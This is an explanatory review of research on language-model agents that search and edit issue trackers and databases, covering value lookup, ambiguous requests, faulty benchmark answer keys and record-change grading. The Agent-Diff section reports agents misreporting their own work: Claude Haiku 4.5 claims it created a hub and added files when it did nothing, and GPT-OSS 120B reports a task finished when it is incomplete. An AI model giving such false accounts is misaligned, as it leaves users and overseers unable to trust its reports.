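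The language model makes the final choice from the ten values, writes the query and runs it with the ordinary Jira search.

### "String handling and Unicode support"

Murali and colleagues published one lookup in detail. The request was for QTBUG tasks "that focus on string handling and Unicode support", and the correct component was "Core: QString and Unicode". Claude Opus 4.6 split the request into two phrases and looked up both at once. These are the scores of the top four components for each phrase:

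| Component | "String handling" | "Unicode support" |
|---|---|---|
| GUI: Text handling | 0.529 | 0.379 |
| GUI: Font handling | 0.359 | 0.367 |
| Core: URL Handling | 0.348 | below the top four |
| Core: QString and Unicode | 0.336 | 0.490 |
| GUI: Complex Input methods | below the top four | 0.341 |

The model chose the correct component, and its query returned the right issues. Murali and colleagues explain that this component appeared in both lists, but so did "GUI: Text handling" and "GUI: Font handling". "GUI: Text handling" had the highest single score and the highest average (0.454, against 0.413 for the correct component), so a program that only combined the scores would have picked the wrong component.

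The model must therefore have relied on what it learned in training. It probably recognised QString as Qt's class for storing text and matched this component's name to both halves of the request. JiraAnchor narrowed 214 names to a shortlist, leaving a problem that language models are good at.

Splitting the request also helped, since the correct component ranked only fourth for "string handling". Without JiraAnchor, the same model used seven times as many tool calls on this request and still chose the wrong component.

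### What the lookup added

Murali and colleagues' second experiment tested JiraAnchor on 217 requests that were not in the first. Each gold query has only two clauses, a project and one categorical value, so a correct answer depends almost entirely on finding that value. There are 72 requests for fix versions, 72 for affected versions and 73 for components, all in the paraphrased style. Nine models answered each request with and without JiraAnchor, and could search Jira in both conditions.

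The table gives execution accuracy without JiraAnchor and then with it:

| Model | Fix version | Affected version | Component | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.2% → 75.0% | 56.9% → 72.2% | 6.8% → 65.8% | 39.3% → 71.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6% → 75.0% | 58.3% → 73.6% | 11.0% → 63.0% | 41.6% → 70.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 56.9% → 72.2% | 66.7% → 77.8% | 12.3% → 72.6% | 45.3% → 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.9% → 73.6% | 61.1% → 76.4% | 13.7% → 69.9% | 46.2% → 73.3% |
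| GPT-4o | 56.9% → 73.6% | 66.7% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 64.4% | 44.9% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% → 72.2% | 69.4% → 79.2% | 21.9% → 71.2% | 52.7% → 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.1% → 66.7% | 63.9% → 63.9% | 12.3% → 63.0% | 45.8% → 64.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0% → 71.0% | 80.6% → 87.1% | 20.6% → 61.9% | 60.1% → 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% → 77.8% | 72.2% → 77.8% | 42.5% → 64.4% | 62.8% → 73.3% |
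| Average | 63.1% → 73.0% | 66.2% → 75.9% | 16.9% → 66.2% | 48.7% → 71.7% |

Every model improved overall, by an average of 23 points. Most of the gain came from components, because their names are the hardest to guess. Versions are easier because a user who wants version 6.6.0 will normally say so, and the model only has to guess how the tracker writes the rest of the name.

The choice of model mattered much less once the models had JiraAnchor. Without it, their averages ranged from 39.3% to 62.8%, but with it, eight of the nine were between 70% and 75%. Pixtral Large, the weakest model in the first experiment, tied for the best score here. For this kind of request, a company might gain more from adding a lookup tool than from paying for a stronger model.

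The agents in the first experiment also had JiraAnchor, but they gained only 2.0 points over models without tools. The queries in that experiment could use any of 15 fields, and many conditions need no lookup. For example, `affectedVersion is not EMPTY` contains no version name. The 23-point gain applies only to requests that depend on a particular component or version, so a company would need to know how common such requests are before estimating the benefit.

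About a third of component requests still failed even with the tool. Either the right component was missing from the ten results or the model picked the wrong one. The first problem requires better ranking and the second requires the model to choose better, but the published scores do not separate them.

JiraAnchor also increased the average time per request from 18.3 to 52.7 seconds, mostly because the tool fetched all the values and recomputed their similarity scores on every call. Token use rose less, from about 32,400 to 40,200. Murali and colleagues suggest saving the embeddings for reuse, although the saved embeddings would not include versions added later.

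### When the lookup made things worse

Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.0% on fix versions without JiraAnchor and 71.0% with it. Murali and colleagues found three ways the tool could cause such failures.

One error was choosing a near match. A request needed version "4.7.0", but the agent chose "4.7" from the results and its search found nothing. Embeddings are poorly suited to telling these names apart because the names are nearly identical as text and close in meaning. The agent should have tried another name from the list after the empty result, but agents with JiraAnchor seldom did so because they averaged 2.0 tool calls per request, just enough for one lookup and one search.

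A separate check could catch some of these mistakes. *Nomad* (2026) describes an agent that searches SQL databases and uses a language model to review candidate values before using them. The model is instructed to reject a candidate if an extra word or suffix makes a difference. A similar rule for Jira would have to treat ".0" as a significant difference while accepting "7.0 (Next Major Release)" for "7.0".

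The agent could also put the right value in the wrong field. Jira uses the same list of versions for fix versions and affected versions, so finding "6.5.0" on the list doesn't show whether the user means the release with the bug or the release with the fix. According to Murali and colleagues, a successful lookup made agents more confident in the wrong field. This is a little surprising, because the experiment's instructions described only the project and the one field each request needed. The mistake may be more common in normal use, where a model has to choose among all the fields.

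Other lookups were unnecessary. One request is for tasks "planned for the 6.6.0 Beta3 release", and the stored value is "6.6.0 Beta3". The agent could have copied the value from the request, but its instructions required it to use JiraAnchor first. For some requests like this, the tool returned a different value, and the agent used that instead.

Murali and colleagues suggest letting the agent skip the lookup when it is confident of the value. This works only if the model is usually right when it is confident, which is doubtful for a name it has never seen. JiraAnchor already fetches the full list of stored values, so it would be simpler to check first whether the request contains one of them exactly. That would prevent most of the unnecessary lookups, and also the "4.7" mistake whenever the user had typed "4.7.0".

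### Was the comparison fair?

Removing JiraAnchor also changed the instructions. The instruction to find exact values with the tool was replaced with "use exact value from user query". This is bad advice for requests that a language model had written to avoid the stored values. A model that followed it for the data structures request would search for a component called "data structures and their operations", which does not exist.

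Some of the 23 points may therefore come from a bad instruction in the baseline and not from the tool. The results for each field fit this explanation. The gain was about 10 points for version requests, which often contained the exact value despite the rule against it, so copying the user's words could work. The gain was 49 points for component requests, which rarely contained the exact value. But component names are also harder to guess, so the same pattern would appear even if the instruction had no effect, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

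Some evidence suggests that models without JiraAnchor could have done better by trying more than one value. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.7 tool calls without it, more than any other model, and had the two highest scores in that condition. Six of the other seven averaged about 1.0 or 1.1 calls, so they usually searched once and stopped. An instruction to use the user's exact words gives little reason to try different ones. But Opus and Flash may just be better at guessing names, or may have memorized more of the Qt tracker.

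A fairer baseline would warn the model that stored names can differ from the user's wording and encourage it to try alternatives. Another useful test would be to put the whole list of components in the instructions. At seven tokens per name, QTBUG's 214 components would take about 1,500 tokens, a small addition to the 32,400 that agents without JiraAnchor used. If models did as well with the list as with JiraAnchor, projects of this size would not need an embedding search.

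A better instruction probably would not remove the whole gain. "Core: Containers and Algorithms" is hard to guess even in five attempts, and even Opus, with its extra searches, got fewer than half of the component requests right. The instruction mainly makes the size of the gain uncertain, as does the use of paraphrases, which may be harder than everyday requests.

The figures for Gemini 3 Flash have another problem. With 72 requests for fix versions, a model can score 56 out of 72 (77.8%) or 57 out of 72 (79.2%), but it cannot score the published 79.0%. The model's results fit a smaller number of requests:

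| Field | Stated requests | Without JiraAnchor | With JiraAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix version | 72 | 79.0% = 49/62 | 71.0% = 44/62 |
| Affected version | 72 | 80.6% = 50/62 | 87.1% = 54/62 |
| Component | 73 | 20.6% = 13/63 | 61.9% = 39/63 |

The other eight models' scores all fit 72 or 73 requests per field. Gemini 3 Flash therefore seems to have results for only 187 of the 217 requests, with ten missing from each field. The paper does not explain the missing results. If those runs crashed or timed out, they should arguably count as failures, which would lower the model's average with JiraAnchor from 73.3% to about 63%, the lowest of the nine.

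The missing runs hardly affect the main result. Counting them as failures changes the average gain by only about 0.2 points, and leaving out the affected model raises it to 24.2. They matter more for the drop in fix versions, the paper's main example of harm from the tool, because that drop amounts to five requests from an incomplete set. A separate question is whether the overall gain could be due to chance, since each model attempted each request only once.

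### The same problem in SQL databases

Researchers have studied this problem longer in SQL, where they call it value linking. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a set of 12,751 questions about 95 databases. Experts added hints, called evidence, to many of the questions. For example, a hint for a basketball database maps the position "center" to `pos = C`. About 70% of the questions require this kind of knowledge about stored values.

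GPT-4 answered 34.9% of BIRD's test questions correctly without the hints and 54.9% with them. People improved by almost the same amount, from 72.4% to 93.0%. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from missing information than from weak reasoning, since people who can write SQL don't know how an unfamiliar database abbreviates "center" either.

These 20 points reflect more than value linking, because some hints supply formulas or other specialist knowledge. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that many hints also repeat parts of the gold query word for word, which can give away the answer. Models can come to depend on these leaks. CodeS-7B, a small model for writing SQL, scored 57.2% after training with the hints, but only 41.7% in a test without the leaked answers. A version trained without hints scored 45.0% on the same test.

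Users don't write expert hints for their own questions, so a practical system has to find that information itself. *SEED* (2025) argues that this is usually possible, because a system can work out three of BIRD's four kinds of hint from the database's structure, descriptions and sample values. The fourth kind, hints about calculations, requires outside knowledge.

*CHESS* (Talaei, Pourreza and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for large databases that looks up values in a similar way to JiraAnchor. A language model picks out the important words in the question. For each one, the system finds the ten stored values with the most similar embeddings and discards any below a minimum score. From each column, it then keeps the value with the smallest edit distance, which is the number of characters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

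This final step would help with version numbers. If a user types "4.7.0", the stored value "4.7.0" has an edit distance of zero and "4.7" has a distance of two, so the step would select the exact match. It would be less useful for components, where the right name may share few letters with the user's phrase.

CHESS also builds an index in advance that groups similar pieces of text, so it can compare the user's words with a small set of likely values instead of the whole database. Talaei and colleagues report that this cut the time per question from five minutes to five seconds. When they replaced the system's retrieval of values and column descriptions with a simpler method, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 59.9%, a difference of seven questions out of 147. Because they replaced both kinds of retrieval together, the result does not show how much retrieving values contributed on its own.

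### One lookup or several?

Both JiraAnchor and CHESS rely on the right value resembling the user's words in meaning or spelling. This fails when a database uses a code. In one of BIRD's databases, "state special school" is stored as "SSS", which an embedding model may not match to the phrase.

DIVER can solve this by testing guesses against the database. It first splits the question into parts, each with about one condition. For each part, a language model makes a guess, chooses one of eight tools to test it, reads the result and revises the guess, repeating this for up to five turns. The tools can check for an exact value, find similar values, list a column's distinct values or read its description. For the state special school, DIVER can list the values, find "SSS" and use the column's description to work out what it means.

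DIVER raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD without expert hints from 32.1% to 43.0%. Stronger systems gained less; CodeS-15B, for example, rose from 47.9% to 50.9%. DIVER also finds the right columns and formulas, so these gains don't come from value linking alone.

Nan and colleagues measured value linking separately, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the gold query's values that a system found with the share of its own values that were right. DIVER scored 79.5, barely more than CodeS's own search, which scored 79.2 without investigating the database over several turns. The difference was larger on the hardest questions, where DIVER scored 72.9 and CodeS 67.6, but CodeS did slightly better on questions of medium difficulty. Repeated investigation seems to be worth the extra turns mainly when the connection between the user's words and the stored value is obscure.

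The tool that lists a column's values was one of DIVER's two most important. In a smaller test of 154 questions, removing it reduced the number of correct answers from 75 to 69, while removing the exact-value check reduced it by only one. But the tool shows at most 20 values, less than a tenth of QTBUG's components. A ranked search like JiraAnchor's is better suited to a list as long as QTBUG's, though a plain list is better for a short set of codes.

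When Nan and colleagues gave CodeS-3B up to 20 values from every column it had retrieved, its F1 score fell from 79.2 to 78.1. This is a reason to be cautious about putting all of a project's components in the instructions, although CodeS-3B is a small model and most of the extra values came from columns unrelated to the question.

DIVER could also reduce accuracy when a question was already clear. On Spider, an older test with smaller databases and more direct wording, the accuracy of DAIL-SQL, a method for prompting GPT-4o, fell from 83.3% to 80.8% with DIVER's longer explanations. JiraAnchor's unnecessary lookups did similar harm.

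No one appears to have compared the two approaches on the same Jira requests. Murali and colleagues chose a single lookup because it is simpler and faster. It also suits Jira, where component names are mostly readable words. A sensible combination would check for an exact match, then run one ranked search, and investigate further only if the query returns nothing or several candidates look equally good.

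Very large lists may need a different solution. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a financial data system that must match company names to more than 20 million records, where approximate text matching is unreliable. The system sends each name to a specialised service that returns the company's ID number, then puts that number in the query. Jira also accepts ID numbers for components and versions, so a lookup tool could return these to avoid spelling errors.

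Some phrases don't resemble any stored value because they depend on how a team works. "Our components" might mean five particular names, which a system couldn't identify by spelling or meaning. Past queries can contain this information. *BIRD-History* (2026) tests whether systems can use old SQL queries to interpret vague questions, and a tool that retrieved relevant fragments of those queries improved all four systems it was added to. A company's saved Jira searches could serve the same purpose.

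## Ambiguous requests and faulty answer keys

Agents failed more than half of Jackal's short requests, even with a Jira search and a tool for looking up stored values. Murali and colleagues examined failures by hand and sorted them into six categories. The table gives an example of each category and its share of the failures on the two hardest styles of request.

| Category | Example | Short | Paraphrased |
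|---|---|---|---|
| Issue type interpretation | The agent takes "bugs" to mean the issue type Bug, but the gold query searches for the word "bug" | 20% | 41% |
| Text field selection | The agent searches the summary for a word, but the gold query searches the description | 31% | 19% |
| Version confusion | The agent takes "version 6.5" to be the fix version, but the gold query uses the affected version | 7% | 8% |
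| Missing fields | The agent leaves out a condition that the request only hints at | 12% | 6% |
| Agent error | The agent writes an invalid query or runs out of steps | 8% | 4% |
| Other | The agent looks for an empty resolution, but the gold query lists particular resolutions | 22% | 22% |

Murali and colleagues describe the top three rows as semantic interpretation failures. These make up 58% of failures on short requests and 68% on paraphrases. Long and literal requests leave less to interpret, and most failures on them were agent errors or fell under "other".

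The researchers conclude that ambiguity is now a bigger obstacle than finding stored values. The failure categories only partly support this, because none covers wrong component or version names. Any such failures are probably counted under "other".

### Why the agent was sometimes right

When a request mentions "bugs", the gold query may contain `summary ~ "bug"`, which finds issues with that word in their title. The agent writes `issuetype = Bug` instead. Most Jira users would prefer the agent's query. A bug report titled "Crash when converting an empty string" has the right issue type, but the gold query would miss it because the title doesn't contain "bug". The gold query would also return a task titled "Explain how to report a bug", which isn't a bug.

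Murali and colleagues accept this, calling the mismatch "a dataset convention rather than a genuine agent error". It arose because Frank and colleagues built Jackal by having a language model write each request from a finished query. Paraphrases had to avoid field names, so they could not include the word "summary", which would have explained what "bugs" meant. Short requests leave it out because they are brief. One example in the instructions for short requests turns a search for priority "P0: Blocker" in the QDS project into "QDS blockers". A single noun can therefore stand for a priority, an issue type or a search word.

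The choice between summary and description is harder still, because neither answer is more natural. The request "crash issues" could come from a gold query that searches for "crash" in the summary or from one that searches for it in the description. According to Murali and colleagues, the field in the gold queries is arbitrary, so the request contains no reliable clue to it. Searching Jira doesn't help either, because both queries are valid and will probably return issues, whichever one is the gold query.

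The agents' instructions told them to prefer the summary for keywords and short titles, and the description for logs and technical details. They also told the agents never to search both fields together. For a real user, searching both would often be the safest choice:

`summary ~ "crash" OR description ~ "crash"`

In Jackal it would usually fail, since it returns every issue that matches in either field and the gold query covers only one.

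A model could learn some of these conventions by training on Jackal's other requests, and Frank and colleagues offer the full set of 100,000 for that purpose. It might learn, for example, that "bugs" often means a search of the summary field. This would raise its score but make it less useful to anyone who wanted a list of bugs.

Version confusion is different, because a person who asks about "version 6.5" usually has one meaning in mind. A release manager probably wants the issues due to be fixed in 6.5, while a support engineer probably wants the faults customers have found in it. The agents' instructions explained the difference between the two version fields, but that doesn't help when the request could refer to either.

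### How high could the score be?

As agents, the nine models averaged 47.3% on short requests, so they failed 52.7% of the time. If every failure of semantic interpretation counted as correct, average accuracy would be:

$$47.3\% + 0.58 \times 52.7\% \approx 77.9\%$$

This figure of about 78% is an upper bound on what these three categories could add. Some of the failures are real mistakes, such as picking the fix version when the request suggests the affected version. Others might have failed anyway because of a second fault, as when an agent that searched the wrong text field also left out a date.

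The calculation also doesn't account for lucky guesses. Text field selection accounts for 31% of failures, or about 16% of all short requests. If agents choose the right field about as often as the wrong one, a similar number of their correct answers were lucky. Removing these requests from a benchmark would remove successes as well as failures, so scores could be far below 78%.

Ambiguity also contributes to failures outside the three categories, such as a wrong guess at the cutoff date for "Stale new features". Many "missing fields" failures have a similar cause, since an agent can't include a condition that the request barely mentions.

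Murali and colleagues do not report how many failures they examined, how they chose them, how many people sorted them or how often those people agreed. They also do not explain how they treated failures with two causes. The nine agents failed about 1,190 short requests between them. If the researchers examined a random sample of 50 failures, the margin of error on the 58% would be about 14 percentage points, and the upper bound could be anywhere from 71% to 85%. With a sample of 500, the upper bound would be between about 76% and 80%.

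### The case for asking

Flaws in the benchmark don't explain all of this. Real requests can be ambiguous too, as about half of the students' questions were in the study by Dörschner and colleagues. An agent that picks one meaning without telling the user will sometimes return the wrong list, whether or not the gold query was sensible.

*Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025) looks at unclear requests for new features in open-source software, and every interviewee said that their first step was to ask clarifying questions. The Jira agents couldn't ask, because their instructions were to make reasonable assumptions instead. Murali and colleagues suggest clarification as a direction for future work.

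Some ambiguities are more worth asking the user about than others. Asking which kind of version a user means is worthwhile because the two lists could be completely different. A user who wants issues about crashes probably doesn't care whether the agent searches the summary or the description, and would find the question annoying. In that case, the agent could search both fields and tell the user that it did.

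### What happens when agents can ask

No one appears to have tested clarifying questions on Jackal. The closest experiment is in *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 received vague requests for SQL queries, such as one to "rank the products" that didn't give the criterion or the direction. The agent could explore the database and question a simulated user before submitting a single query. The simulated user was a second copy of the model that had the missing details.

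On 171 requests with an average of 3.6 ambiguities each, accuracy was 22.8% when the model had to write the query in a single turn and 74.3% when it could interact. Asking questions may not explain the whole difference, since the interactive agent could also explore the database. When the researchers told the agent how many questions to ask, accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, which is stronger evidence that asking helps. But ten questions would annoy most users, and about half of the questions were unimportant or had no answer.

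Two other studies tested agents that could choose whether to ask for clarification. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks that require several software tools. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each database request, such as leaving "quick" undefined in a request for "quick pit stops". The table compares the results for one Claude model in each study.

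| Test | Model | Could not ask | Could ask | Had all the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 74.3% | 100% |
| Pu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 39.3% | 90.7% |

All three groups chose tasks that strong models could solve with complete information, which is why the values in the right-hand column are so high. Li and colleagues kept 171 of 300 tasks. The gains would be smaller on tasks that are also difficult for other reasons. In the lower two rows, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which is a more lenient standard than in the top row.

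In the test by Trinh and colleagues, even when the model could ask about missing details, it solved fewer than half as many tasks as it did when given all of them. The researchers had designed the gaps to be impossible to guess, and a query passed only if it resolved every gap. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex's covered only 14%, and its accuracy fell from 86.0% with all the details to 5.3% with details missing.

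An agent can score well by guessing what an ambiguous request means. Li and colleagues found that their agent got the right answer in 40.4% of the tasks without asking about every ambiguity, which was more than half of its correct answers. A correct guess scores the same as a correct answer reached by asking, but the next user may mean something else by the same words.

### Why agents don't ask

Agents that are allowed to ask questions may still guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models vague workplace tasks and a tool for contacting the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in 100 sessions. It was also the best agent in the Jira experiment, where it gained the most from tools, and it might have kept guessing there even if its instructions had allowed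 questions.

Instructions affect how often a model asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was ready to answer or that the user was a busy executive. Across 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when told the user was ready and 124 when told the user was busy. It also made less progress on the tasks when it asked fewer questions.

Agents seem least likely to ask for clarification when nothing stops them from finishing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, with different parts of the instructions made vague or left out. When the goal was unclear, agents often failed to finish, and some stopped to ask. When the rules about what they were allowed to do were unclear, they finished almost as often as with full instructions, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73 percentage points. Huang and colleagues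 estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete much of the unfinished work but would prevent few of the violations. A vague Jira search is more like the second case, because the agent can always write some query and has no obvious reason to stop and ask once Jira returns a plausible list.

Agents may also fail to ask questions they had planned. When Li and colleagues told their agent to plan its questions, it planned 4.1 on average and asked 3.3. After a few answers it became confident and wrote the query without asking the rest. The researchers then put the questions on a list outside the conversation and blocked the agent from submitting until it had asked or deliberately dropped each one. Accuracy rose to 81.3%, compared with 74.3% for the agent that asked freely. The share of tasks with both a wrong answer and an unasked ambiguity fell from 17.0% to 8.2%. On a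 second set of 225 requests, the agent with the list asked more of the right questions, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%.

The best time to ask is early, but not necessarily before doing anything else. On short tasks with several tools, Gulati and colleagues found that agents succeeded 78% of the time if they learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through, 50% if they learned it after three tenths, and 40% if they never learned it. These figures come from only 18 combinations of task and model. But Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only 11% of the gaps when it couldn't look at the database, because many gaps became visible only there. This suggests that a Jira agent should make a quick lookup and then ask. If it finds "6.5" used as both a fix version and an affected version, it can ask which one the user means.

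### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

Some answer keys are wrong. τ-bench, a widely used test from 2024, includes 50 tasks in which an agent works as an airline's customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer and using tools to change bookings. Researchers at Princeton University run a public tracker of agent reliability based on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The tracker's page for the full test, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks.

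A second page, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives scores for the other 26 and describes what was wrong with the tasks left out. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by making a cancellation it forbids. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks asked for changes to flights on past dates.

Removing these tasks raises the scores considerably:

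| | All 50 tasks | 26 tasks without known faults |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 agents | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Highest score | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Lowest score | 21.3% | 32.1% |

The faulty tasks also narrowed the score differences between agents. The highest and lowest scores are 37.5 points apart on the full test and 51 points apart on the clean one.

These averages imply that agents passed about 25% of the faulty tasks, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of all failures. The faults did not cause all of those failures, since agents also failed 38% of the clean tasks. If the faulty tasks were otherwise as difficult as the clean ones, the faults would explain about a third of all failures. Some passes are also suspect, because an agent that passed a task with a policy-breaking answer key may have done something that a real airline would not want.

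The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected many tasks. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, the 2026 version includes more than 75 fixes. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable.

Jackal would need a similar check. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an agent that could serve as a model. The agent tests each gold SQL query step by step against the database, then reports errors and ambiguities to human experts.

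The text field problem is easier to fix. When a request doesn't name the field, a grader could accept the results of searching the summary, the description or both. Other researchers could rescore the final queries in the transcripts from Murali and colleagues without running the models again, although the live tracker's records have since changed. Testing requests with an unclear version requires a simulated user who knows which one is meant, so that an agent can earn credit by asking.

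## Agents that search and change workplace records

If an agent runs the wrong search, the tracker is unchanged and the user can search again. A wrong change stays in the tracker after the conversation ends, and colleagues who never saw the request may act on it.

Many changes start with a search, so an error in the search can carry over into the changes. In one test task for Linear, an issue tracker that competes with Jira, the agent must count the members of every team, then create a high-priority issue in each team smaller than the largest, requesting the number of people needed to match the largest team's size. If the agent miscounts the largest team by one, every issue it creates will contain the wrong number. Correcting the count later does not correct the issues, and a manager may already have acted on one. In Jira, an automation rule can start another agent when an issue's status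 changes, so a wrong status could trigger more work before anyone notices.

### Comparing the records before and after

The staffing task is one of 224 on which *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models. The tasks cover Linear, Slack (messaging), Box (file storage) and Google Calendar, and 57 of them use Linear. The agents worked on replicas, programs the researchers wrote to imitate each service's API (application programming interface, the set of requests a service accepts from other software). They sent these requests by writing short commands instead of choosing from a list of named tools.

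A task needs 1 to 24 requests, with an average of 5.3. About two-thirds of the tasks leave out an identifier that the agent has to look up.

Scoring has four steps:

1. A program copies all the service's records before the agent starts.
2. It copies them again when the agent finishes.
3. It lists every record that the agent added, deleted or modified.
4. It compares this list with the task's conditions, ignoring a few fields such as the time of the last update.

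Any change that the conditions don't explain is a side effect, and a single side effect reduces the task's score to zero. For a task with a set of conditions $A$:

$$s = c \sum_{a \in A} \mathrm{met}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{met}(a)$ is 1 if the agent satisfied condition $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is 1 if there were no side effects and 0 otherwise. The agent passes the task only if it satisfies every condition without side effects. A model's score for a service is the points it earned divided by the points available, so tasks with more conditions count for more.

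In one Calendar task, GPT-OSS 120B did everything except delete a calendar called "Old Courier Shifts", then reported that it had finished. It scored 87.5% and failed the task. If it had deleted the wrong calendar, it would have scored zero.

### Labelling one issue

A shorter Linear task asks the agent to add the label "RL" to "the login issue that John Doe recently commented on". The request contains neither the issue's number nor the ID of the person or the label. According to Pysklo and colleagues, the task takes at least four requests. One way to do it is:

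1. Search the list of users for John Doe and get that user's ID.
2. Retrieve the user's comments and find the latest one on an issue about logging in.
3. Look up the ID of the "RL" label.
4. Update the issue.

Suppose that the issue is ENG-42 and already has the label "Bug". (These details are invented.) In the last step, the agent sends Linear a new list of labels that contains only "RL", which replaces the old list. The comparison would find three changes:

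| Change in the records | Does the task explain it? |
|---|---|
| ENG-42 gains the label "RL" | Yes |
| ENG-42 has a new "last updated" time | The program ignores this field |
| ENG-42 loses the label "Bug" | No, so the score is zero |

A grader that checked only whether ENG-42 had the "RL" label would have passed this attempt. On a real team, the login fault would no longer appear in searches for issues labelled "Bug", and nobody would have a reason to look for it.

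The rule also fails some harmless changes. An agent that added a comment explaining the new label would score zero, though some users might welcome the comment.

Value grounding matters when agents change records as well as when they search them. In another Linear task, GPT-OSS 120B had to create a high-priority issue and sent the priority as "HIGH". The replica returned an error, which specified that the value must be a whole number but not which number meant high priority. The agent guessed 3 instead of the correct value, 2.

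### Results by model and service

The table gives each model's score for each service and the share of all 224 tasks that it passed. The agents had no API documentation, and the figures are averages over three attempts at each task.

| Model | Linear | Slack | Calendar | Box | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94.8 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 76.6 | 76% |
| Devstral 2512 | 91.5 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 74% |
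| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.0 | 77.5 | 62.2 | 80.3 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 82.0 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 68.4 | 65% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 88.2 | 82.2 | 72.3 | 66.5 | 64% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.5 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.0 | 77.1 | 75.7 | 58.5 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.6 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 45.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20.9 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 33.7 | 29% |

The best of the nine models failed about a quarter of the tasks. The nine include none of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so current agents would probably do better.

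Linear was the easiest service for six models, but the two weakest models did worse on it than on any other service. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that Linear suits most models because its API follows predictable conventions.

DeepSeek scored 94.8 on Linear, while the best model in Frank and colleagues' test got only 22.7% of paraphrased Jira requests right. The gap is less surprising given how different the requests are. Jackal's paraphrases deliberately avoid the stored names, whereas the published Linear tasks mostly give the names of labels, people and teams. Changing a record is not necessarily harder for a model than finding one, but mistakes in changing records do more harm.

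The paper also gives each model an overall score, but these scores are inconsistent with the scores for the four services. An overall score should be an average of the four, with the same weights for every model. GPT-OSS 120B's overall score is 68.5, almost equal to its lowest service score, Calendar, so Calendar must have most of the weight. With those weights, Qwen3-VL could score at most about 72, but the paper gives it 79.2. The share of tasks passed does not depend on these weights.

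### What API documentation adds

Without documentation, the agents knew only the service's name, web address and a short description, and had to learn its API by trying requests. The researchers also ran the test with documentation in the instructions. The instructions were between 3,200 and 10,000 tokens long with documentation for only the service being tested, and about 22,300 tokens long with documentation for all four services.

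The table shows the average change for the nine models, in percentage points for tasks passed and in points for the score:

| Service | Tasks passed, relevant documentation | Tasks passed, all documentation | Score, relevant documentation | Score, all documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | +14.0 | +14.8 | +10.0 | +7.6 |
| Calendar | +8.4 | +7.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Linear | +6.3 | +4.1 | +1.7 | −4.0 |
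| Slack | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| All four | +7.0 | +6.8 | +2.4 | +0.2 |

Documentation helped agents pass more tasks but hardly changed their scores. Tasks with many conditions count more toward the score, so Pysklo and colleagues conclude that documentation mainly helped with simpler tasks.

The improvement on Box came largely from tasks that used hubs, which are shared collections of files. Box released its API for hubs in July 2025, too late for most of the models to have seen it in training. Relevant documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on tasks that used hubs and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Devstral gained about 31 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the rest.

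One of these tasks is to create a hub containing eight files of results. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to use collections, an older Box feature, and received an empty reply. It then told the user that it had created the hub, added all eight files and checked the result, though it had done none of this. With the documentation, it used the right requests and got full marks.

Too much documentation can lower an agent's score. On Linear, the average score fell by 4.0 points when the instructions also covered the other three services, and GPT-OSS 120B's score fell by 14.9 points. A company that connects one agent to many programs could have the same problem.

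### Searching across Slack and GitHub

Each Agent-Diff task uses only one service. At work, the reason for a change is often in another program, such as a Slack conversation in which the team agreed to drop a feature. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find this kind of information. Its agents searched Slack conversations and GitHub, where developers keep code and track issues, but could not change anything in either. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can read a decision in Slack and update the tracker to match.

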